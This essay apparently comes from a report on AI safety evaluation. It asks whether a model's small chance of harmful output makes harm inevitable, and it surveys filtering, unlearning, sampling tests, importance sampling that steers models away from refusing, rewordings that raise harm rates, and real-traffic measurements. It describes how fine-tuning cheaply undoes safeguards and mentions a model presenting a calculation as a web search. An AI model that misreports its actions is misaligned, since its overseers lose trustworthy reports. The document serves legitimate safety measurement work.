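Developers can also remove text about a dangerous subject before training. Researchers often test this on medicine, as a harmless stand-in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, and a judge rated its free-form medical answers about ten times less correct.

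A score at chance means the model can't tell the right option from the wrong ones, but it doesn't give the probability that the model will state the right answer unprompted. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. It reports how much each method raises the log loss per token on correct medical answers, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. A rise of d multiplies the probability of an n-token answer by exp(−nd), which gives the following figures for the paper's models with about a billion parameters.

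| Method | Rise in loss per token | Factor for a 10-token answer | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 1.27 | 3 × 10^-6 | 0.10 million |
| Removing tokens | 3.04 | 6 × 10^-14 | 0.23 million |
| RMU | 4.69 | 4 × 10^-21 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 2 × 10^-18 | 2.09 million |

RMU is an unlearning method applied after training that disrupts the model's internal representation of the subject. DETER removes medical documents and regularly trains the model to predict some of them badly. The last column shows how much further training on medical articles it takes for the model to predict such articles as well as the unfiltered model does.

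If the unfiltered model gives a particular 10-token answer 10% of the time, removing documents lowers this to about 3 in 10 million. With 2.6 billion requests for it a day, the answer would still appear about 800 times daily. After RMU, it would appear less than once in a billion years on average. Both probabilities are positive, but only the first is large enough to matter. These estimates rely on averages over many questions. They also cover only one exact wording, and the same fact in other words may be much more likely.

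Further training can also easily reverse a low probability. RMU lowers the probability most, but training on 0.15 million more tokens undoes the reduction. Undoing DETER's reduction takes about 14 times as many tokens, which is still only 0.01% of the model's original training text. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found filtering much more durable. The study removed documents about dangerous biology from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models scored at chance when tested on each possible answer separately, and they resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject. The two studies measure recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stop when the model predicts medical articles well again, which may happen before it has learned particular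 facts. O'Brien and colleagues test answers to specific questions.

The filtered biology models still did well on questions about the missing knowledge when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An assistant that can search the web may therefore have a high probability of stating a fact that was never in its training data.

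## When repeated use makes a harmful output certain

Training can make a harmful answer extremely improbable but can't rule it out. The next step of the positive-probability argument is about repetition: if harm is possible each time, it must happen eventually. In its simplest form, this step has four premises:

- Every use has a probability of harm above zero.
- The uses are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others.
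- The probability doesn't shrink as use continues.
- The number of uses has no limit.

If each use has a probability p of harm, it is harmless with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent uses are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For any fixed p above zero, (1 − p)^n approaches zero as n grows. With unlimited use, harm therefore occurs almost surely.

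In the earlier example of a million queries with p = 10^-6, the chance of no harmful answers, (1 − p)^n, is almost exactly 1/e, or about 37%. The chance of at least one is therefore 63%, even though the expected number of harmful answers, n × p, is 1. The chance of exactly one harmful answer is also 37%, of exactly two 18%, and of three or more 8%. It takes about 3 million queries to raise the chance of at least one harmful answer to 95%, and about 7 million to raise it to 99.9%.

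The table gives the chance of at least one harmful answer for several values of p. The last two columns use ChatGPT's 2.6 billion messages a day, with one answer per message.

| p | A million uses | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10^-9 | 0.1% | 93% | nearly 100% |
| 10^-12 | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 61% |
| 10^-900 | 10^-894 | 3 × 10^-891 | 10^-888 |

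In all four rows p is positive, so harm occurs almost surely with unlimited use, but in the last row this has no practical consequences.

The uses don't have to be independent, as long as each has a probability of harm of at least p whatever happened in earlier uses. The chance that n uses in a row are harmless is then at most (1 − p)^n, because each further use multiplies it by at most 1 − p.

Without that condition, the conclusion can fail. Suppose a company installs a filter that has a 50% chance of working perfectly. If it doesn't work, each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful. Before anyone uses the system, each future answer therefore has a 0.5% chance of being harmful. If the answers were independent, harm would be certain in the long run, but here there is a 50% chance that it never happens. As harmless answers accumulate, it becomes more likely that the filter works, so the chance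 that the next answer is harmful approaches zero.

### Why a positive probability is not enough

The probability of harm can also shrink because the system changes. Suppose engineers keep improving it, so that the first use has a 1/4 chance of harm, the second 1/9, the third 1/16 and so on. The chance that all of them are harmless is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …

After n uses, this product equals (n + 2) / (2n + 2), which approaches 1/2 as n grows. There is therefore a 50% chance that no harm ever occurs, even though every use has a positive probability of harm.

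A dispute on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety, was about the same mistake. In January 2023, a group there proposed "semiotic physics", which treats a language model as a system that moves from one token to the next, as a physical system moves between states. Their first proposition was that the probability of any sequence of tokens approaches zero as the sequence gets longer.

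Commenters objected that this is false in general. One gave the example of a model that writes simulated coin flips and always continues a run of zeros with another zero. Each step has a probability of one, so the endless run does too. Another pointed out that the proof fails even though a softmax never gives a probability of exactly one. If the model has written n zeros and writes another with probability 1 − 1/n^1.001, every step has some chance of breaking the run, but the infinite product is still positive. Starting from two zeros, the product is about 5 × 10^-435, while the proposition required the limit to be exactly zero.

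The example is plausible. The group had sampled coin flips from OpenAI's ada model and found that after four or five identical results, the model tended to keep repeating that result, with a probability close to one at each step.

In February the group repaired the proposition by assuming that there is a single positive number ε such that, with at most finitely many exceptions, no token has a probability above 1 − ε. The probability of a sequence then shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero. One commenter had suggested that real models might satisfy this assumption because a model with a limited context length has finitely many possible contexts, and the smallest of finitely many positive numbers is positive. The group accepted that a model stuck in a very strong loop might still be an exception. Rounding can create such an exception, because if the probabilities of all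 other tokens underflow to zero, the top token has a probability of exactly one.

### The Borel–Cantelli condition

A uniform lower bound on the probability of harm is enough to make harm certain, but a weaker condition also works. The Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two standard results in probability theory, concern an endless series of events with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on:

- If the sum of the probabilities is finite, then almost surely only finitely many of the events happen.
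- If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then almost surely infinitely many of them happen.

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, use the lemmas to prove that, if every p_n is less than one,

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… = 0 exactly when p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … = ∞

The result also has a short direct proof. Since 1 − p is at most exp(−p), the product is at most exp(−(p₁ + p₂ + …)), which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, then from some point on the remaining probabilities add up to less than 1/2. The chance that at least one of those later events happens is less than 1/2, so their part of the product is more than 1/2. The earlier part is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so the whole product is positive.

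The sum is the expected number of harmful answers over all time. If uses are independent, harm is certain when that number is infinite; otherwise, there is some chance that harm never happens. In the example with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is about 0.64. If the probabilities were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they would also approach zero, but their sum would be infinite and harm would be certain.

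Du and colleagues used this condition to study whether a language model's texts always end. They call a model "tight" if its texts almost surely end. In one of their small networks, as in the earlier example where about 58% of runs never stop, the stopping probability is always positive but shrinks exponentially. These probabilities have a finite sum, and about 30% of the network's texts never end. In another example, the probability of stopping is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and every text almost surely ends, although about one in 1,000 continues past 1,000 steps.

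They then prove that every transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, is tight if it has a fixed number of layers. The proof has four steps:

1. The vectors that enter the first layer come from a bounded set, because the vocabulary is finite and the numbers that encode position are bounded.
2. The attention step, which combines information from different parts of the text, outputs weighted averages of its inputs. An average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, however long the text is.
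3. The other steps are continuous functions, which keep a closed and bounded set closed and bounded. After any fixed number of layers, the vectors therefore still lie in one such set.
4. The softmax gives the end-of-text token a positive probability everywhere on that set. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its minimum, so there is some ε above zero below which this probability never falls.

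If the probability of ending is at least ε at every step, these lower bounds sum to infinity, so the text almost surely ends, even if the steps aren't independent. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of lecture notes, restates the general condition, which lets the lower bound depend on the text's length but not its content, as long as the sum is still infinite.

As Du and colleagues note, the proof relies on the softmax and doesn't cover functions that can output zeros. The result also depends on the decoding rule. In one of their tight models, greedy decoding picks the same letter forever and never ends the text.

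Every token has a probability of at least ε = exp(−R)/V, so any given answer of m tokens, harmful or not, has a probability of at least ε^m for every prompt. Suppose that for every prompt, the judge counts at least one answer of m tokens or fewer as harmful. The probability of harm is then at least ε^m each time the model is used, so the sum of these probabilities over endless uses is infinite.

So the argument is valid for a single fixed model with plain sampling, exact arithmetic and unlimited use. But the probability bound it relies on can be as small as the 10^-900 in the table.

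### A controlled system with random noise

Control engineers face a similar question about machines exposed to random disturbances. Suppose x is a drone's distance in metres from its planned path, positive to the right and negative to the left. Each second, the controller halves the distance and a gust of wind adds a random amount w:

x′ = 0.5x + w

The drone is safe as long as x is between −5 and 5, and it starts at 0.

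First, let w have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which has no largest value. The drone is least likely to leave the safe range when x is 0, where leaving takes a gust of more than 5 metres in either direction. Such a gust has a probability of about 5.7 in 10 million. The chance of leaving within the next second is therefore always at least that high, so the drone almost surely leaves eventually. This takes only about 70,000 seconds on average, or less than a day, because the drone is often some distance from 0. From x = 4, for example, the controller brings it back only to 2, so a gust of 3 metres is enough, and the probability of leaving is more than 1 in 1,000.

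Now suppose gusts can't exceed 2 metres. The drone can be at most 2 metres from the path after one second, 3 after two, and 3.5 after three. It never reaches 4, so it stays in the safe range however long it flies. More generally, if gusts can't exceed c, the drone always stays within 2c of the path.

| Largest gust | Farthest from the path | Leaves the safe range |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | Almost surely |
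| 2.6 | Just under 5.2 | Almost surely |
| 2.5 | Just under 5 | Never |
| 2 | Just under 4 | Never |

With a limit of 2.6, the drone can leave only after several near-maximum gusts in a row in the same direction. That is extremely rare, but its probability has a uniform lower bound, so over unlimited time it almost surely happens.

General theorems explain the difference. *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) covers closed and bounded safe ranges and systems whose behaviour varies continuously with their state. It proves that the chance of staying safe forever is zero from every starting point exactly when the safe range contains no "absorbing set", a region that the system has no chance of leaving once inside. Gaussian gusts can push the drone out of any region within the safe range, so the range contains no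 absorbing set. For bounded noise, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) shows that some starting point has a positive chance of staying safe forever exactly when the safe range contains a region that no permitted disturbance can push the system out of. With gusts of up to 2, the range from −4 to 4 is such a region.

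Tkachev and Abate also show that a very small change to a system can break a guarantee for all time. Consider a system that is certain to stay safe forever. If at every step there is instead a small chance δ that its next state comes from another distribution, which sometimes lands outside the safe range, the chance of staying safe forever drops from one to zero, however small δ is. If the drone with limited gusts had a one-in-a-trillion chance each second of being blown off course, it would almost surely leave the safe range eventually, but the chance of this happening in the first million seconds would be about one in a million.

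For this reason, engineers often guarantee safety only for a limited time. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) give an example in which Gaussian noise has at least a 30% chance of causing a failure at every step, even with the best possible control, so no guarantee for all time is possible. They bound the chance of leaving the safe range within K steps. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) takes the same approach to Gaussian noise. For the drone with unlimited gusts, the chance of leaving the safe range within the first 1,000 seconds is at most about 1.5%.

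Experts have also made mistakes about guarantees meant to hold forever. A 2021 paper claimed to prove that a certain type of controller keeps a noisy system safe forever with probability one, and several later papers relied on that result. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the claim with a simple example. Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, meets the theorem's conditions when the safe range is zero and above. But a walk that starts at zero has a 50% chance of being below zero at any given later time.

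They also found that unbounded noise doesn't always make failure certain. If the controller acts continuously and pushes back hard enough as the system nears the edge, the system almost surely never reaches it, because the controller can respond before the noise has moved the system far. The push must grow at least as fast as a certain multiple of one over the distance to the edge; growing as one over the square root of the distance isn't enough. A language model's sampler is more like the drone, because it picks a whole token in one step.

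### How language models differ from the drone

The drone's position carries over from one second to the next, but most conversations start afresh. If the drone went back to 0 every second, its risk would stay at the minimum of 5.7 in 10 million, about 1/26 of its usual risk. Restarting conversations can similarly stop one bad answer from making the next more likely. But restarting doesn't bring the risk to zero, and with unlimited use harm would still be certain.

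Companies also replace their models, so no model faces unlimited use. A model that answers 2.6 billion messages a day for a year gives about 10^12 answers, and whether harm is likely depends on how p compares with one in 10^12. If each new model produces fewer harmful answers than the last, harm may never occur, even over an endless series of models. Suppose the first model is expected to produce 0.1 harmful answers over its lifetime, and each later model half as many as the one before. The expected total across all models is 0.2, so the chance that any of them ever produces a harmful answer is at most 20%. This requires p to fall faster than use grows, and a new model can be worse than the one it replaces.

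The biggest difference is that engineers can't limit the wind, but they can choose how a language model samples. They can lower the temperature, set some tokens' probabilities to zero or stop using random numbers. With the drone, a limit on the gusts gave a guarantee because the safe range was a simple interval and the drone's range of movement was easy to calculate. Harmful texts have no such simple boundary, and many consist entirely of common words. The designer also doesn't choose users' prompts, which are another disturbance.

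### Errors within one long answer

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar argument in 2023 about single answers. If each token has a probability e of being a mistake, and mistakes are independent, then an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. He concluded that models writing one token at a time are "exponentially diverging" and doomed to fail on long outputs.

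Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that real models write coherent texts many pages long, which would be nearly impossible if the formula were right. They argue that some tokens matter much more than others. In one study they cite, only about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant parts of the text. They therefore use two error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

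Here k is the number of key tokens, such as those that state a fact or a logical step, and e_non is the much lower error rate of the other tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the other 910 tokens have an error rate of 1 in 100,000. The answer is then correct about 40% of the time.

Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that k may stop growing in long texts, and that reliability would then no longer depend on length. By the Borel–Cantelli condition, this also requires e_non to fall fast enough that its sum over all token positions is finite. If e_non stays at 1 in 100,000, a text of a million tokens is still almost certain to contain a mistake. Even if e_non approaches zero, the sum is infinite when it falls only as fast as one over the token's position. The paper presents its model as a synthesis of other work, and nobody has yet measured the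 two error rates and k together.

Errors also aren't independent, and one error can make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model of this, in which the error rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate at the first step and c is the strength of the effect. With q = 0.1% and c = 0.05, the rate reaches 1.1% by step 50. These values are illustrative, and the paper doesn't estimate them from data. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two models often got the last digit of an arithmetic answer wrong when they wrote the whole answer themselves, but did better when given the correct earlier digits. One possible explanation is that the network detects an error in the text so far and predicts more errors.

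LeCun's formula also treats every mistake as final. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes in its own analysis that later tokens can never undo an earlier error. But models often correct mistakes partway through an answer. Suppose a model's reasoning has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 10% chance of getting back on track at each step. In the long run, it will be on track about 91% of the time, no matter how long the text gets.

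Whether an answer is harmful often depends mostly on its first few tokens, so the later ones are not separate chances of harm. In the example of the stranger's address, the answer starts with "yes" 1.8% of the time. The formula gives an 84% chance of harm if each of 100 tokens carries that risk independently, but the chance stays at 1.8% if only the first token matters. Correction helps less with harm than with accuracy, because a model that retracts an address has already revealed it.

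## How large the probabilities of harmful outputs are

The argument that harm must eventually occur applies equally to a probability of 10^-900 and a probability of one in a thousand, so the actual probability has to be measured. For small open models given plainly harmful requests, the probability of a harmful output is often around one in 10,000 or higher.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

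Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of test questions. One request asks for help with a deceptive email to get people's bank details. They used the requests as written, without adversarial prompts. Each model answered each request once by greedy decoding and 10,000 times by sampling at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

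| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to five requests under greedy decoding, but about 230 requests got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. This can happen even if the model rarely gives a harmful answer to a request. If the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, the chance of getting at least one in 10,000 tries is 63%. If the probability is one in a million, the chance is 1%. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer is therefore roughly the share with a harm probability of one in 10,000 or more.

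The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

### The judge's mistakes

A small trained classifier judged all these answers, and the paper gives no error rate for it. One false alarm among a request's 10,000 answers is enough to put that request in the last column. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, about 18% of requests would get a false alarm, which would account for Olmo's entire result. A rate of one in 7,400 would account for Llama-3.1-8B's 74%.

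Missed harmful answers have much less effect on this measure. If a request gets five harmful answers and the judge misses half of all harmful answers, it still has a 97% chance of catching at least one. Errors are therefore more likely to make the last column too high than too low.

False alarms probably don't explain the whole table, though. The same judge graded all five models, and if its false alarms were equally common for each, they could put at most about 18% of Llama-3.1-8B's requests in the last column. But models refuse in different ways, and some refusals may be easier to mistake for help. One answer that the judge scored as harmful began with a warning that the act was illegal and then offered "general steps", which may or may not be harmful depending on what they are.

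### What zero failures show

Olmo gave no harmful answers to about 257 of the requests. Its probability of answering these harmfully isn't zero, but 10,000 harmless answers limit how high it can plausibly be.

The 95% upper bound is the harm probability p at which the chance of n clean answers in a row falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 10,000 clean answers, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If the true probability were higher than that, 10,000 clean answers in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

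This "3/n rule" is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers tests with some failures. If k of n answers are harmful, the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer harmful answers is 5%. One harmful answer raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The method can also give a range for p, such as a 95% range of about 0.0005 to 0.0018 when 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful.

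Small tests therefore give only a loose upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled between 20 and 100 answers per prompt. Even if none of them is harmful, the bound is 14% for 20 answers and 3% for 100.

To support a claim that the harm probability is at most one in a billion, a tester needs about 3 billion answers with none harmful. If one is harmful, the tester needs about 4.7 billion answers in total. A model that only just meets the standard, with a harm probability of exactly one in a billion, has only a 5% chance of passing the test by giving 3 billion harmless answers. That chance is 74% for a model with a harm probability of one in 10 billion, and 97% at one in 100 billion.

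A large company could run this test for one prompt. At 200 tokens each, 3 billion answers come to 600 billion tokens, which Google's models process in about 19 minutes when handling requests from outside software. But the result would apply only to the prompt, or mix of prompts, that was tested.

The judge's errors are a bigger obstacle. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of the 3 billion answers, and people would have to check every flagged answer. If the judge misses a tenth of harmful answers at random, the bound rises only from 3/n to about 3.3/n. If it never detects a certain kind of harm, the test gives no bound on that kind.

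### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate a small probability with far fewer answers. The tester samples from an altered model, called the proposal, that gives harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the alteration. If P(y | x) is the original model's probability of answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the proposal's, the estimate from k answers is

h(x) ≈ (1/k) Σ [P(y_i | x) / Q(y_i | x)] × J(y_i)

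where J is 1 if the judge counts the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that the proposal makes 100 times as likely counts for only a hundredth as much, so the estimate is correct on average.

In the earlier example of the stranger's address, the assistant's answer starts with "yes" with probability 0.0179. Plain sampling of 1,000 answers gives about 18 that start this way, and the estimate has a typical error of about 23%. Suppose instead that the answers are sampled from a proposal that starts with "yes" half the time. About 500 of 1,000 answers then start with "yes", each with a weight of 0.0179 / 0.5, or 0.0358. The estimate is still 500 × 0.0358 / 1,000 = 0.0179, but its typical error is only about 3%. Plain sampling would need about 55,000 answers to be as accurate.

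Angell and colleagues made their proposals by changing the models' internal activations so that refusals became less likely. The weights can vary enormously for long answers because the ratio P/Q is a product over all the tokens. If each of 200 tokens is 3% less likely under the original model than under the proposal, the ratio for the whole answer is about 0.002. They therefore used the proposal to generate only the first part of an answer and the original model to generate the rest, where the ratio for each token is exactly 1. They also blended the two models' probabilities, which ensures that the proposal can produce anything the original can. They chose the strength of the change, the blend and the switching point using a tenth of the requests, then used the same settings for all of them.

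The estimates from 1,000 proposal answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain ones. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 plain answers would have only a 5% chance of including at least one harmful answer.

The method can underestimate the probability of a harmful output, and the error is hard to detect. If the original model can give two kinds of harmful answer and the proposal makes only one of them common, a sample of 1,000 will probably miss the other kind. The estimates are still correct on average over many repetitions, but almost every one will be too low.

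The lowest estimates are also hard to check. The comparison with plain sampling left out requests that had no harmful answers in 10,000 tries. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 × 10^-12. At that rate, it would take about 600 billion plain samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. For the same request, the method estimated a probability of zero for Qwen2.5-7B, which means only that no answer in the sample counted as harmful.

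The method also requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as ChatGPT.

### How wording changes the probability

Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not meant to get around the models' training. For a question about spreading hostility to foreigners, Phi-4's harm probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording, about 200,000 times as high.

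The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so they also checked by directly sampling 100 answers to each of 100 requests, first in the original wording and then in the wording with the highest estimate. The table shows how many requests got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

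Some of the rewordings also softened the request. In one original request, the user wants to dispute a card payment to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. The rewording keeps the admission of fault but drops the word "trick". A model that responds differently to the two may be reacting to a real difference in meaning.

The worst wording of a prompt can account for most of the average probability of harm. If one of 25 wordings has a 19% chance of producing a harmful output and the others have almost none, a user who picks a wording at random has about a 0.8% chance of getting a harmful output.

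### When the chance lies in the prompt

Because prompts differ so much, testers also need to know how often a prompt from a given source leads to a bad answer. Before Angell and colleagues' work, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used tiny models with one to four layers and greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the prompts. These were random strings of tokens, such as English words or pieces of computer code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token next.

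To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran the models on 4.3 billion random prompts. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best. It drew prompts from an altered distribution that favoured those that made the target token more likely.

Wu and Hilton's other approach doesn't need to find a prompt that causes the event. For each prompt, they split the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits into two uncorrelated parts. They then combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 lists into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, and it was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate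 than plain sampling.

Such a method could be useful when prompts that cause harmful outputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. No feasible search can find an input that produces a given code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

More recent work has applied related ideas to larger models, though not to harmful answers. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. By learning which values caused failures and sampling them more often, they reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. But they left out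 model-problem pairs with too few failures to study, so these savings apply only when failures are common enough to find.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. They keep the prompts with the most extreme answers, make small changes to them, and repeat. If each of five rounds keeps the top tenth, the last group represents the most extreme one in 100,000 prompts. The method doesn't require access to a model's weights. They used it to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give excessively long answers.

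Length suits this method because it increases gradually, whereas a judge that scores every refusal as zero does not show which prompt is closest to a harmful answer. The prompts were also artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating their results as rates in real use.

### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

A tester who has measured the harm probabilities of some prompts can estimate the risk from new prompts of the same kind. If one prompt in 1,000 has a harm probability above 0.1, a batch of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one. Angell and colleagues applied this reasoning to 30% of their rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But testers can't use it to predict how often probabilities will exceed the highest one in the test.

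Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond that point. Let Q(n) be the harm probability that one prompt in n exceeds. A test with 1,000 prompts gives a direct estimate of Q(100), and a rough one of Q(1,000), but not of Q(100,000). They convert each harm probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, allows only three shapes for the upper tail under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, in which the score rises in a straight line with log n:

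−log(−log Q(n)) ≈ c + d log n

The constants c and d are fitted to the ten highest scores in the test, and the line is extended from there. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a harm probability above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^-4. For prompts ten times as rare, the exponent is multiplied by 2/3, from -6 to -4. If the same pattern holds for the next two tenfold steps, the exponent would go to about -2.7 and then -1.8. One prompt in 10,000 would then have a harm probability above 0.002, and one in 100,000 would have one above 0.017.

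To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous substances. They measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict results for 90,000. But the average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average are both right, the other 28% of forecasts missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

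Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because it can be calculated without sampling. The true probability of harm includes every other wording of that information and can be much higher. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted those containing a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. This count can include harmless answers, since a key word can also appear in a safety warning.

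The tests covered extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to ChatGPT's 2.6 billion messages a day would require more than six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger scales, but the further the line is extended, the more a small error in its slope distorts the forecast. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which fails if users change their wording in response to refusals.

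### Rates in real traffic

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured harmful answers in the real use of much larger models. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last answer in each conversation. The table gives the number of answers per 100,000 that it placed in five of the researchers' categories.

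| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.4's rate for violent wrongdoing is about one answer in 6,300. At that rate, 2.6 billion answers a day would include about 410,000 such answers. The sample excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data, so the rate elsewhere may differ. The categories are also broad, and the rates don't show how serious each case was.

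Grader errors can also inflate these rates. If the grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers in a category, it adds 10 per 100,000 to that category's rate, nearly as much as the whole rate for non-violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.4. Differences between models are hard to interpret because rates often varied more from week to week for one model than between models.

These rates are averages over all traffic, so they combine how often people make harmful requests with how often the model complies. A rate of 16 per 100,000 could mean that one request in 1,000 seeks help with violence and the model complies with 16% of those requests, or that one in 100 does and the model complies with 1.6%.

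Williams and colleagues also tried to forecast the rates before a model's release. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had the new model write another. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. It concerned a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

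OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million answers has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but at 2.6 billion answers a day it would occur about 260 times a day.

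## Which texts top-k and nucleus sampling exclude

The softmax gives every token a positive probability, but the decoding rule can set some of those probabilities to zero. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri et al., 2025) lists the decoding settings used for eight open models. Most are the defaults, and all of the settings cut off unlikely tokens. Llama 3.1, for example, uses nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, and Qwen 3 combines nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 with top-k at k = 20. If such a rule excluded every harmful answer, the probability of a harmful answer would be exactly zero.

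### The exact rules

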